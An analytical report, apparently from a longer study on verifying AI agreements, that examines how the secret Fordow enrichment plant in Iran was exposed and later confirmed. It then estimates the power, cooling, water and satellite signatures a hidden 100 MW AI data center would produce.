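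In a second article, Porter (2009) explained why Iran had dropped the stricter rule in March 2007. The United States had sent a second aircraft carrier group towards the Persian Gulf that winter, and newspapers reported that it might attack. On 27 March the two carrier groups began a joint exercise with about 100 aircraft, and two days later Iran told the IAEA that it would return to the older rule. An Iranian politician, Hamidreza Taraghi, said soon afterwards that Iran should not volunteer information about its nuclear sites because the Americans might misuse it.

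This motive is plausible, since drawings of a plant would help anyone planning to bomb it. But it counts against Porter's other claim. If Iran dropped the rule to keep information about its sites from reaching the Americans through the IAEA, it did mean to hide new plants from the inspectors, at least until the older rule required Iran to report them.

His account also depends on Iran having started the enrichment plant after March 2007. The construction dates make this doubtful but don't rule it out. If the governments that dated the design work to 2006 were right, Iran was already planning Fordow when it dropped the rule, and it had a reason to drop it that was unrelated to aircraft carriers. In December 2009 Iran repeated that it had chosen the site for enrichment only later. Iran could have supported this with dated drawings, but the agency asked for the design documents again in January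 2010 and Iran had still not answered by mid-February.

Porter's suggestion that Iran wanted to act before the plant's purpose became visible is even weaker. The equipment that revealed this purpose was inside the mountain, out of satellites' view, so Iran could have waited longer if satellites had been its only worry.

### What disclosure gained and what it cost

The main gain was access for inspectors. Iran agreed on 4 October to let them in, and they first entered the plant on 26 October. By mid-February 2010 they had made five visits, and Iran had still not installed a centrifuge. Because the plant was now under regular safeguards, Iran would have had to expel the inspectors to enrich uranium there without the IAEA's knowledge.

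The White House officials said that this set back Iran's nuclear weapons program, but would not say by how long. Iran lost the chance to run the plant in secret, but disclosure does not seem to have delayed the plant itself. In October 2009 Iran told the IAEA that Fordow would start in 2011, and it did.

The diplomatic gain is harder to measure. On 23 September, around the time Obama told him about Fordow, Medvedev said publicly that sanctions were sometimes inevitable, a change from Russia's earlier position. But Obama had dropped plans for missile defense bases in Poland and the Czech Republic the week before, which may have influenced him just as much. The Chinese were more skeptical and wanted to know what the inspectors found. An American official told the New York Times that after Iraq, other governments did not want to "buy a pig in a poke".

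In return, the three services had to reveal some of what they knew. The White House official called the information very sensitive and said sharing so much of it with Russia, China and Germany was an extraordinary step. The State Department told its embassies to pass on the main points only orally. Earlier instructions had allowed a written text, so embassies that had already handed one over had to ask the recipients to be discreet.

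Iran could learn a lot even from the public version. The Americans had announced the planned number of centrifuges, the installation work inside the tunnels and how few Iranian officials knew about the plant. An Iranian investigator looking for a spy could have started with the people who knew these details. The intelligence services also gave up the chance to keep watching an unsuspecting Iran, which might have led them to the source of Fordow's uranium or to other secret sites.

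The three governments had less to lose by revealing the plant if Iran already knew that the site was under surveillance, which is one reason the dispute over the letter matters. Staying silent would have protected much less after 21 September, because Iran had admitted to a new plant and would probably have been more careful from then on whether or not the three governments spoke.

Disclosure did not make Iran more open about its next plants. In late 2009 it announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. When the IAEA asked about their designs and schedules, Iran cited its withdrawal from the stricter rule and replied that it would provide the required information "if necessary".

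## What inspectors and seized documents confirmed or corrected

IAEA inspectors walked through Fordow's tunnels in October 2009 and confirmed nearly everything the three governments had said that September about the equipment and its scale. The Iranian planning documents that Israel seized in 2018 mainly concern the plant's origins. They contradict Iran's account and that of the Institute for Science and International Security, the research group that had done the most to identify the site publicly.

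### The first inspection

On 26 and 27 October, inspectors carried out a design information verification, which compares a plant with its declared design. Iran had sent a preliminary version of the design with a letter of 18 October. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran gave the inspectors access to every area. They photographed the cascade piping, took environmental samples and assessed the plant's capacity. They confirmed that Iran was building the plant to hold sixteen cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in all.

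The plant had no centrifuges yet. The mounting pads, pipes and cold traps were in place, but crews had not connected the equipment. Iran said that some of the equipment had come from Natanz, and that workers at Natanz would assemble Fordow's centrifuges. A search near the mountain would therefore not have found a centrifuge workshop.

This matched the American account that equipment was going in before the centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran reveals it has a second uranium plant* (2009) reported that spy satellites had also watched the site for deliveries of narrow piping and vacuum equipment, but did not report that they had seen any.

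Some early press coverage wrongly implied that the plant was already operating. An AP story, printed in The Financial Express as *Iran tells IAEA it is building second enrichment plant*, reported that Iran's letter did not specify when the plant had started operating or what centrifuges "it was running". The plant was not running any, and American officials had said that it was not yet operational, so the phrase probably came from a loose description of a vague letter. President Ahmadinejad understated the plant's progress when he called it an ordinary facility "in the beginning stages". The inspectors found construction well advanced.

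AP's next story, published in The Financial Express as *New Iran uranium enrichment site raises concerns* (2009), described Fordow as unfinished but suggested that Iran had a network of sites, some with much faster centrifuges. Iran told the inspectors that it planned to install only the old IR-1 at Fordow but could adapt the plant for newer types. In a New York Times article reprinted by the USAF Counterproliferation Center, officials had already correctly said that the machines would be P-1s, the Pakistani design that the IR-1 copies. The government's talking points, however, had said that the type was unknown.

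The IAEA also had extensive design information from several governments and found it consistent with the plant. This is better evidence than the centrifuge count alone, but the governments had largely compiled that information together. European and Israeli services helped the CIA prepare the presentation for the IAEA, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA: Israel helped prepare report on Qom plant*.

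The inspectors could not tell from the equipment when Iran had decided to install it at Fordow. Crail reported, citing a diplomat familiar with the investigation, that Iranian officials pointed to the size of the cascades as evidence that the tunnel was not originally designed for enrichment. Fordow's cascades were to have about 190 machines each, compared with 164 at Natanz, and the Iranians said they had changed the number to fit the available space.

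### The Al Ghadir documents

The archive that Israel seized covers the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons program from the late 1990s until 2003. It includes papers on a secret enrichment plant called Al Ghadir, which Albright and colleagues identified as Fordow.

One table gives 23 September 2001 as the start date for work on the plant and 18 March 2004 as the finish date. When officials drew up the table in the first half of 2002, they expected the plant to be 10 percent complete, but the actual figure was zero. The September date was therefore a planned start, and the digging probably began later. This fits the IAEA's dating of the first construction to between 2002 and 2004.

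Several drawings try out ways of fitting cascades into the main hall, which was to be 250 m long and 13 m wide. In one of these, labeled option A, each cascade fills a strip 2 m wide and 21 m long, with four centrifuges across. If the spacing is the same in both directions, there is a machine every half meter:

21 / 0.5 = 42 rows

42 × 4 = 168 centrifuges per cascade

18 cascades × 168 = 3,024 centrifuges

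That is almost exactly the capacity inspectors confirmed in 2009. It also weakens Iran's argument about cascade sizes. Planners designing a tunnel for enrichment still have to fit the cascades into it, and these planners were comparing several arrangements before the hall was finished.

Albright and colleagues also see a weapons purpose in the way option A divides its 18 cascades into two groups of six, one of four and one of two. They think the first twelve cascades would have enriched uranium from about 3 to 20 percent, the next four to 60 percent and the last two to 90 percent. The groups would shrink because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is gone after the first step. This is plausible, but the drawing alone is weak evidence for it. A standard production unit at Natanz also has 18 cascades, so the planners may have been fitting a Natanz unit into a tunnel and grouping the cascades to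 suit the space.

A draft agreement between Iran's civilian nuclear agency and its Defense Ministry is much more explicit. It assigns the ministry to enrich uranium hexafluoride from 3 percent to over 90 percent, which is weapons grade, and commits the civilian agency to supplying the 3 percent material. The draft is undated, but Israeli officials placed it in 2001. Albright and colleagues infer that the ministry would have done the work at Al Ghadir.

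Another document puts the capacity of the Al Ghadir tunnel at 45 kg of weapons-grade uranium hexafluoride a year, but Albright and colleagues rely on what Israeli briefers told them for this claim. That much gas contains about 30 kg of uranium, enough for one or two bombs if each takes 15 to 20 kg.

The figure is realistic. Fed with uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, 3,000 centrifuges would make about 28 kg a year if they performed like those at Natanz. The U.S. government made a similar estimate in 2009, and nothing made public indicates that it had seen the document by then.

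### Matching the papers to the mountain

All of this applies to Fordow only if Al Ghadir is the same site. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, published the first match one day after Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed a tunnel plan on television. They laid the plan over a satellite picture and found that the plan's entrances lined up with Fordow's. The main hall also appeared to run parallel to the mountain's ridge, which makes sense if the builders wanted as much rock as possible overhead. The 2019 study repeated the comparison with more drawings.

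Overlaying a drawing on an image can mislead, because analysts who are free to shift, turn and resize the drawing can always line up its two entrances with two in the image. The match is evidence only if the drawing also has a third entrance or a known length that fixes its scale. The Al Ghadir plans give the size of the hall, so an accidental match is much less likely.

ThePrint's *The ‘secret’ Iran nuclear facility ‘exposed’ by Israel has been around*, a separate reading of satellite pictures, also found that the plan fitted the mountain. The plan lacked a rear portal and an emergency exit, as would be expected if Iran added them after an early design. ThePrint dated the start of tunneling to 2004, which is probably too late, because the June 2004 picture already shows covered portals and a pile of rock.

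The archive also contained a ground-level photograph of support buildings under construction, labeled as the Al Ghadir project site. Albright and colleagues matched it to Fordow's support area and dated it to 2004 or earlier. Analysts match a ground photograph to a satellite picture by finding features visible in both, such as buildings, roads and the outline of hills, and checking whether one camera position would produce the same arrangement. The stage of construction helps with the date, because a photograph of a half-built wall must be older than a picture that shows the wall complete.

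These matches establish Al Ghadir's location but not its purpose, since the plan of a missile store built there would have fitted the mountain equally well. The evidence of purpose comes from the cascade layouts and the written documents.

### The theory of a converted tunnel

In September 2009 Brannan, at the institute, had instead theorized that the site was a converted military tunnel. He relied on press reports and on the contrast between a lull in the early pictures and heavy digging in those from 2009. In November, with more pictures, he still thought the civilian nuclear agency could have chosen this tunnel from others around the country.

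The theory fit Iran's story that it had reused a shelter, and it was useful to people who doubted the American account. In early October, IPS cited Brannan's work in an article that questioned whether the plant was illicit.

The documents led the institute to reverse its view. By 2019 Albright and colleagues had concluded that Iran began the tunnel as an enrichment plant for its weapons program. In their 2018 article, Albright and Pabian wrote that they had "long assessed" such an origin. They may have adopted that view after 2009, but their institute published a different one in the weeks after that year's announcement.

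Brannan had interpreted a lull in construction as a change in the site's purpose. Iran halted the Amad Plan in late 2003, after the United States invaded neighboring Iraq and while IAEA inspectors were scrutinizing Iran's nuclear sites. The lull in the pictures most likely shows the same project on hold. A converted missile store and a paused enrichment plant would both have looked like two covered portals beside a pile of rock, so the early pictures could not favor either explanation.

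Iran had hundreds of tunnels, so his starting point was reasonable for one about which nothing else is known. But by 29 September he knew that this one had become an enrichment plant. He then needed to explain how secret enrichment plants come to be in tunnels, and the number of missile stores in Iran is little help with that. With hindsight, the 2007 U.S. intelligence estimate was also a public clue to the pause. It had said that Iran stopped its weapons program in the fall of 2003, less than a year before the first of the pictures that showed little progress.

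He was right that construction surged and that the site passed from the military to the civilian agency at some point after 2003. Iran's version is partly right in the same way. But the documents contradict the claim that the tunnel had no connection with enrichment until 2007.

Governments with better pictures were no better at identifying the site's purpose. According to Albright and colleagues, the allied services had labeled Fordow an "enigma site" because they could not agree on what it was for. The IAEA had also reportedly known about the site for several years without working out what was inside.

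*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, where Iran dug a tunnel for making uranium metal parts for bombs. Israel and the United States knew about the tunnel but did not recognize it as nuclear. Iran had bought the equipment but not yet installed it when the order to stop came, so even a spy inside the tunnel might have seen only empty rooms.

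The earlier origin also changes the legal dispute over Fordow. If Iran had already begun the plant by 2003, when it accepted the early-reporting rule, it should have reported the project then. Iran's best remaining defense would be that it abandoned the plant in 2003 and made a new decision later. The archive has no information about what happened at the site after 2003 that could test this claim.

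### How far the documents can be trusted

Everything outsiders know about the archive has come through Israel, which considers Iran an enemy and opposed the 2015 nuclear deal. Its agents took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimate to be a fifth of the archive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that the Israelis were confident this was a representative sample, but nobody outside Iran can check the other four-fifths.

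Arnold and colleagues, a Harvard group, visited Israel in January 2019 at the government's invitation and saw papers from the archive that Israel had selected. They had no authentication experts with them and could not read Persian. They wrote that they could not confirm with certainty that the papers were genuine, or rule out that other papers in the archive would support Iran's side. They still found the case for authenticity convincing because the material was so detailed and agreed so well with public records.

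Iran rejects the archive altogether. Its UN mission called the idea that Iran would leave sensitive papers in "some random warehouse in Tehran" "laughably absurd". Iran also still says it designed Fordow only for low-enriched uranium. Iran Watch attributes the claim that the plant was connected with the Amad Plan to the Israeli government instead of stating it as fact.

The tunnel match does not rule out forgery, because Fordow's entrances had been public since 2009 and a forger could have drawn a plan around them. But a forger would also have had to invent the rest of the archive, and Israel gave complete copies to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France. IAEA inspectors had been visiting the halls for years and were well placed to catch a mistake. Wholesale forgery therefore seems unlikely. Selective disclosure is a more realistic concern, especially for claims that rest only on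 Israeli briefings, such as the 45 kg capacity and the dates assigned to undated papers.

### What Iran meant to make there in 2009

Even genuine documents from before 2004 cannot show what Iran intended five years later. The best evidence of its intent then comes from the first inspection, but the IAEA did not publish that evidence at the time.

Albright and colleagues report that the inspectors found piping in one hall that suited the declared product, uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. In the other hall, crews were tearing out all the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the feed section, where ovens called autoclaves turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas. Iran said it was doing this work because it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger autoclaves.

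Some inspectors suspected that Iran was removing evidence that a hall was meant to produce weapons-grade uranium. Too much highly enriched uranium in one container can start a chain reaction, so it has to be kept in small tanks, which need only small ovens. The feed section was too small for the much larger tanks used for natural uranium, which suggested that Iran had planned to feed the hall with enriched uranium. The instruments and the equipment for removing the product also seemed to suit a smaller flow of gas than a low-enrichment plant would have. These inspectors thought the first hall would enrich uranium to 20 percent and the second would take it to 90 percent in two steps.

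The inspectors doubted that Iran had just planned badly in a cramped tunnel, because it had already installed about 8,300 centrifuges at Natanz and knew how large an autoclave was. A rebuilt hall could also help explain why Fordow did not start until December 2011, although American officials had expected it to be ready in 2010.

The IAEA report of November 2009 mentions no dismantling and says that the plant matched the declared design. Both accounts can be true, because Iran submitted that design after the plant's exposure and had a month to start alterations before the inspectors arrived. The later account, by Albright and colleagues, also says that all the piping was gone by a second visit two weeks after the first. That detail is doubtful, because the IAEA report, dated almost three weeks after the first visit, mentions no second one and schedules the next for the end of November. The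 inspectors' October photographs of the cascade piping could probably settle what the second hall looked like.

There is also evidence against Albright and colleagues' theory. A government reportedly found a drawing, apparently from 2007, that shows low-enrichment cascades planned for Fordow, but it gave no public details. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have prepared the drawing as a cover story, as a fallback in case the site was discovered, or as one of two alternative designs. Any of these is possible, but if a low-enrichment drawing can always be explained as a cover story, it is hard to see what document could count against their theory. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, saw the inspection results and called the plant "nothing to be worried about".

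The inspectors' suspicion also does not quite fit the older plans. In option A, two-thirds of the cascades are for the first enrichment step, but the inspectors suspected that only half were. Option A was an early sketch, so the conflict is not serious, but the two pieces of evidence do not confirm each other in detail.

Iran's later declarations also do not settle whether Fordow was built as a weapons plant or a backup plant. In September 2010, Iran told the IAEA that one hall would make low-enriched uranium and the other would be used for research on newer centrifuges. After the switch to 20 percent uranium in 2011, it declared that it would make both 20 and 3.5 percent. Albright and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign that the government was struggling to find a civilian use for a weapons plant. But a government whose secret backup plant had been exposed might have changed its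 plans just as often.

A weapons plant would also have needed a supply of low-enriched uranium. Gerami and Acton (2009), in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?*, thought Iran would probably not risk diverting material from its declared sites, and asked what else it might be hiding. Leonard Spector, a nuclear weapons expert, told the *Los Angeles Times* that Iran might have planned to use uranium from Natanz. The Amad planners had prepared for something like both sources: enriched uranium from the civilian agency, and the program's own mine and conversion project. No public evidence shows which source, if any, Iran had in mind for Fordow in 2009.

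The evidence for a weapons purpose is therefore strong for the plant Iran began before 2004 and weaker for the one inspectors entered. The stripped hall makes it more likely than not that Iran wanted at least the option of making weapons-grade uranium there in 2009, but that judgment depends heavily on an account published ten years after the visit.

The table compares the main judgments from before the October 2009 inspection with the later evidence.

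| Judgment | Who made it | Later evidence | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tunnel was for uranium enrichment | The three governments | Cascade pipes, mounting pads and cold traps | Yes |
| It would hold about 3,000 centrifuges | U.S. government | Sixteen cascades, about 3,000 machines | Yes |
| Equipment was going in ahead of the centrifuges | American officials | Equipment in place but unconnected, no centrifuges | Yes |
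| The centrifuges would be P-1s | Officials quoted in the New York Times | Iran planned to install only IR-1s, a copy of the P-1 | Yes |
| The plant could operate in 2010 | American officials | It started in December 2011 | No, though exposure may have delayed it |
| Design work began in 2006 | Several governments | Tunnel and cascade drawings from before about 2004 | No, unless they meant a later redesign |
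| It was an ordinary military tunnel, converted after March 2005 | Brannan | Plans for an enrichment plant from the start | No, if the documents are genuine |
| It was meant to make bomb material | U.S. government | Explicit plans before 2004, disputed evidence for 2009 | Yes for the original plan, unsettled for 2009 |

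## The traces a hidden data center would leave

Fordow needed so little electricity that its power line could have served almost any tunnel. A large AI data center needs at least a hundred times as much, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the operators have to remove. To see how this affects hiding one, we can compare Fordow with a data center that draws 100 MW.

Such a site is small by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI data centers, lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known in late November 2026, with 1,037 MW of computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 percent to these power figures.

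### What a data center contains

The main equipment in an AI data center is its accelerators, chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Each server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors and memory, and the servers stand in racks in large halls. During training, thousands of accelerators work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so builders pack them close together. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the reach of copper cables between racks at about 3 m and that of common optical cables at about 50 m.

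They also estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators use about 70 MW alone and 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. A 100 MW site could therefore run at most about 65,000 of them. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so a site as efficient as Colossus 2 would do the work of about 90,000 H100s if 77 of the 100 MW reached the computing equipment.

A state without access to the best chips would get much less computing capacity from the same power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with 170 MW of computing equipment. At that rate, the 100 MW site would match only about 37,000 H100s, so the state would need to hide more than twice as much power to match a site with the best chips.

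The chips need a substation, standby generators, and chillers or cooling towers, much the same equipment as an underground plant needs. At an ordinary data center, much of this equipment is outdoors.

### Clearing the land and putting up the halls

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual stages of construction. Crews clear the site, lay the foundations, and put up the steel frame, roof and walls. They then install the cooling and electrical equipment and test the finished facility. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At Fordow, at least four and a half years passed between the restart of visible work and the start of enrichment.

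Land clearing is easy to see in satellite pictures. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free ones in which each pixel covers 10 m by 10 m, so a site of 100,000 square meters fills a thousand pixels. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used these pictures to look for sudden changes in the ground at large American data centers. It found a sudden change at nineteen sites, and at fourteen the loss of vegetation was substantial. A desert site has few plants to lose, but new roads and leveled soil would still show.

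Satellite images can also show the inside of the building for a few months, after crews pour the foundations and before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use the floor layout in these images to estimate the number of rack rows. This would not work for a data center built in a tunnel.

The organization followed the whole sequence at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna Data Centers, planned twenty halls of 5 MW each on a footprint of 100,000 square meters, which makes Ajman a convenient model for the 100 MW example. The analyst compared archived pictures from Google Earth and Sentinel-2 with the company's announcements:

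| Date | Satellite pictures | Khazna's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units | None yet for this location |
| 14–15 October 2024 | Site outline and the beginnings of a road | Work has begun, and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 3–21 April 2025 | Foundations incomplete on 3 April | "Steel structures" complete (21 April) and first phase due in December 2026 |
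| 22 August 2025 | Steel frame still missing at the eastern end | |
| 13 November 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

The October announcement that work had begun was accurate, but the announcement about the steel was probably wrong. The April picture alone does not prove this, because Khazna had another 18 days to work before it made the claim. The August picture is much stronger evidence, because part of the foundation was still bare four months later. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Its original schedule was also unrealistic, because it had promised to finish in 15 months and most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to testing.

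These pictures were easy to interpret because Khazna had said what it was building. In May 2024, the fenced yards could have belonged to almost any construction project.

### Substations, power lines and generators

A 100 MW load is far too large for the ordinary local line that could have supplied Fordow. At 20,000 volts it would need about 2,900 amps, compared with 35 for the centrifuge plant. Engineers would use a high-voltage line instead. At 230,000 volts the current falls to about 250 amps, but the line needs tall pylons and a large substation at the end. They could bury the cable, although the open trench would probably be visible in satellite images.

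Substations also give analysts a rough idea of a site's capacity. At Colossus, the first large data center of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations. The local utility had published a picture labeling one as 8 MW and another, still planned, as 150 MW. The third was about as large as the second, so the federation's analyst inferred another 150 MW. In May 2025, the utility confirmed that it was building a substation to supply that much. The estimate depended on the utility's label for the similar substation.

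In many countries, substations are indoors. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this is common in hot places such as the Emirates, and Epoch AI has seen it in China. The building hides the transformers, but any overhead lines leading to it are still visible.

A hidden site could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Diesel generators could have run Fordow on one tanker load of fuel every four days, but a 100 MW data center would need 20 loads a day. Gas turbines are more practical because a buried pipeline can supply them, but a turbine that turns 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity would release about 186 MW of waste heat while supplying 100 MW to the data center. The data center would turn that 100 MW into heat as well, so the site would have to get rid of about 286 MW.

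Turbines are also easy to recognize from above by their air filters and round exhaust stacks. At Colossus, local officials had considered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but pictures taken from an airplane by April 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite picture from 19 October 2025, by which time xAI had permission to keep 15. A chartered airplane could not fly over a secret site in a hostile country, but a good commercial satellite picture would also have shown the turbines at Colossus.

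Satellites can detect the turbines' exhaust even when the turbines themselves are hidden. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, which is about 1.5 km from the data center. They used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. To make the faint plume stand out, they rotated the images so the wind direction matched, then averaged two weeks of them. They calibrated the result against smokestack measurements from seven ordinary power plants.

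The plume was first detected in December 2025, when the plant was emitting about 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. From March to mid-August 2026, emissions averaged 870 kg an hour, about 19 times the rate expected from the permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. As of late July, only 14 of the 69 turbines on the site had such controls.

A 100 MW plant would be much harder to detect this way. Gauld and colleagues estimate that turbines without pollution controls emit 0.93 g per kilowatt-hour, or 93 kg an hour for 100 MW. They would probably have missed such a plant, because the random error in one of their two-week estimates was more than 200 kg. They would almost certainly miss a plant with good controls, because even the 47 kg an hour expected from all 41 permanent turbines at Colossus 2 would have been undetectable. They also knew where to look and could subtract the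 pollution that was there before the turbines arrived.

### Cooling equipment

Cooling equipment is the best visible guide to a data center's size. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, are blocks with a few large fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans. Both need open air, so builders put them on the roof or beside the building.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization converts these units into an estimate of power. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and measure them. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit. The rest is simple arithmetic:

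computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = computing power × ratio of total to computing power

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. For the second ratio, Epoch AI usually assumes 1.2 for the most efficient large companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

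Most estimates are less precise. Judging by the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. When Epoch AI could check its estimates against another figure, such as the number of chips at a site, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But it had tuned the model partly on the same data, so errors may be larger at new sites. Its further analysis suggests that four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus, the method gave 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The method is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a gigawatt site, but not to show that a state has exceeded a 100 MW limit by 20 percent.

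The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard halls are a more serious problem for anyone looking for a hidden site, because they have no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of accelerators. A builder could copy this design to hide the cooling from satellites, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

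### The same load inside a mountain

The airflow formula used for Fordow shows the difficulty of putting a large data center underground. With air alone, and a rise of 15 degrees between intake and exhaust, 100 MW requires:

100,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) = about 5,500 cubic meters per second

At 10 m per second, that air would need about 550 square meters of shaft cross-section. A single round shaft would have to be 26 or 27 m across. The operators could instead use about a dozen tunnels as large as the portals at Pickaxe Mountain, but they would need about a dozen more to bring in fresh air. Faster air would need less space, but doubling the speed would roughly quadruple the pressure the fans have to overcome.

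Real data centers would need more air. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes measurements at four mainly air-cooled sites near Phoenix, with capacities of 36 to 169 MW. Their exhaust was about 8 to 14 degrees warmer than the surrounding air. With those temperature differences, cooling 100 MW would take between 5,900 and 10,400 cubic meters of air a second. An operator who let the equipment run hotter, so that the exhaust was 30 degrees warmer than the surrounding air, would need only half the original 5,500 cubic meters a second, but the shaft would still have to be nearly 19 m wide.

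Evaporation is more compact. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules as it evaporates, so removing all the heat this way takes:

100,000,000 / 2,400,000 = about 42 kg per second, or 3,600 tonnes a day

Delivering that much by tanker truck would take 120 loads of 30 tonnes a day, too many to be discreet. A buried pipe only 16 cm wide could carry it, so the water supply need not be conspicuous. Operators also have to flush out some water before minerals build up in the towers, which often adds about a quarter to consumption. In a dry region, a neighboring town might notice the demand, because the site would compete for wells or need a pipeline.

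The towers need about 1,700 cubic meters of air a second to carry the vapor away, if each kilogram of air picks up 20 g of water. That is a third of the flow for dry cooling. The fans on Google's Omaha towers have a combined area of about 160 square meters for each 100 MW, which would pass a similar 1,600 cubic meters a second if the air moved at 10 m per second. On cold days, the vapor can also condense into a white cloud above the towers.

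The table compares the 100 MW site with Fordow, using the upper estimate of 1.2 MW for Fordow. The floor area ranges from that of a dense layout to Ajman's full footprint. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, estimates 2,000 square meters for 10 MW, and the dense figure scales this up to 100 MW.

| Requirement | Fordow at 1.2 MW | Data center at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 10.5 million kWh | 876 million kWh |
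| Air, if it removes all the heat | 66 cubic meters a second | 5,500 cubic meters a second |
| Exhaust shafts at 10 m per second | 7 square meters | 550 square meters |
| Water, if evaporation removes all the heat | 43 tonnes a day | 3,600 tonnes a day |
| Floor area | 3,250 square meters (main hall) | 20,000 to 100,000 square meters |
| Spoil from the halls | 39,000 cubic meters | 240,000 to 1.2 million cubic meters |

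The spoil figures use the same hall height and swelling factor as the Fordow estimate. Even the dense layout would produce about six times as much rock as Fordow's main hall. Removing it over two years would take 33 trips a day by trucks that carry 10 cubic meters. An old mine with large enough chambers would avoid most of that digging, but it would not reduce the heat.

The most practical design would carry the heat out in water and release it outside the mountain. If the water warms by 10 degrees, the flow is about 2,400 liters a second, which fits in a pipe 1.2 m wide at 2 m per second. A second pipe would bring the cooled water back. Both would fit easily in an access tunnel, so the mountain could have ordinary portals and modest ventilation shafts. Satellites could still see the coolers at the other end of the pipes. The builders could make them harder to associate with the mountain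 by putting them a few kilometers away, or beside a factory that already has cooling towers.

### Rivers, the sea and closed loops

Some data centers use little water because they circulate it in a closed loop, carrying heat from the chips to radiators. This nearly eliminates the need for 3,600 tonnes of water a day, but radiators that don't evaporate water need about 5,500 cubic meters of air a second. The operator would therefore need a large field of fans in place of a water pipeline that analysts might never notice.

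Storing the heat underground would only delay its release. Fordow's main hall has a volume of about 26,000 cubic meters. A chamber of that size filled with water would absorb the heat of a 100 MW data center for about 15 hours while warming by 50°C.

A river can remove the heat without cooling towers or large fans. The site would take in 2.4 cubic meters of water a second and return it 10 degrees warmer. Once mixed in, this water would warm a river carrying 50 cubic meters a second by about half a degree. In a stream with a fifth of that flow, the rise would be 2.4 degrees, which anyone with a thermometer could measure. Many such rivers are too narrow for ordinary thermal cameras on satellites, so the intake and outlet might be easier to spot from space than the warm water. The need for a river also narrows the search by ruling out desert mountains like Fordow's.

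Seawater can absorb far more heat. Teague and colleagues calculated the surface warming from a 150 to 200 MW cluster of sealed pods on the seabed, 35 m down, which is about the depth of current commercial pods. In a current faster than 0.17 m a second, even the 200 MW cluster would warm the surface by less than 0.3 degrees, which is within natural variation. In a lake or a sheltered inlet, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees, and by 2.4 degrees in summer, when the heat stays in the top 10 m. A 100 MW site in the same calm water would cause about two-thirds of that rise.

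They conclude that outsiders would be more likely to notice the construction. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables that such a site needs. Repairs would also be difficult. When Meta used 16,384 H100s to train one of its Llama 3 models, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Technicians often have to reseat or clean a connection by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed pod.

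A data center on the coast would avoid the repair problem and could still use the sea for cooling. If it discharged the warm water at the surface, satellites might detect the plume. Teague and colleagues cite a study that tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km. But that plant releases roughly a hundred times as much heat as a 100 MW data center would, and discharging the water offshore at depth would make the plume even fainter.

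### What thermal satellites can see

Thermal satellites measure the temperature of surfaces such as roofs, soil and water. They do not directly measure the warm air that leaves a fan, so a data center can release 100 MW of heat without all of it showing up in thermal images.

The Landsat satellites provide the best-known free thermal pictures. According to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating temperatures in cities, they record surface temperatures every 16 days with an accuracy of about 3 degrees. A site as large as Ajman fills about ten of their 100 m pixels, as many as Bernstein wanted for a diffusion plant, which has warm roofs. But fans carry away most of a data center's heat, and much of its roof may look like any warehouse roof.

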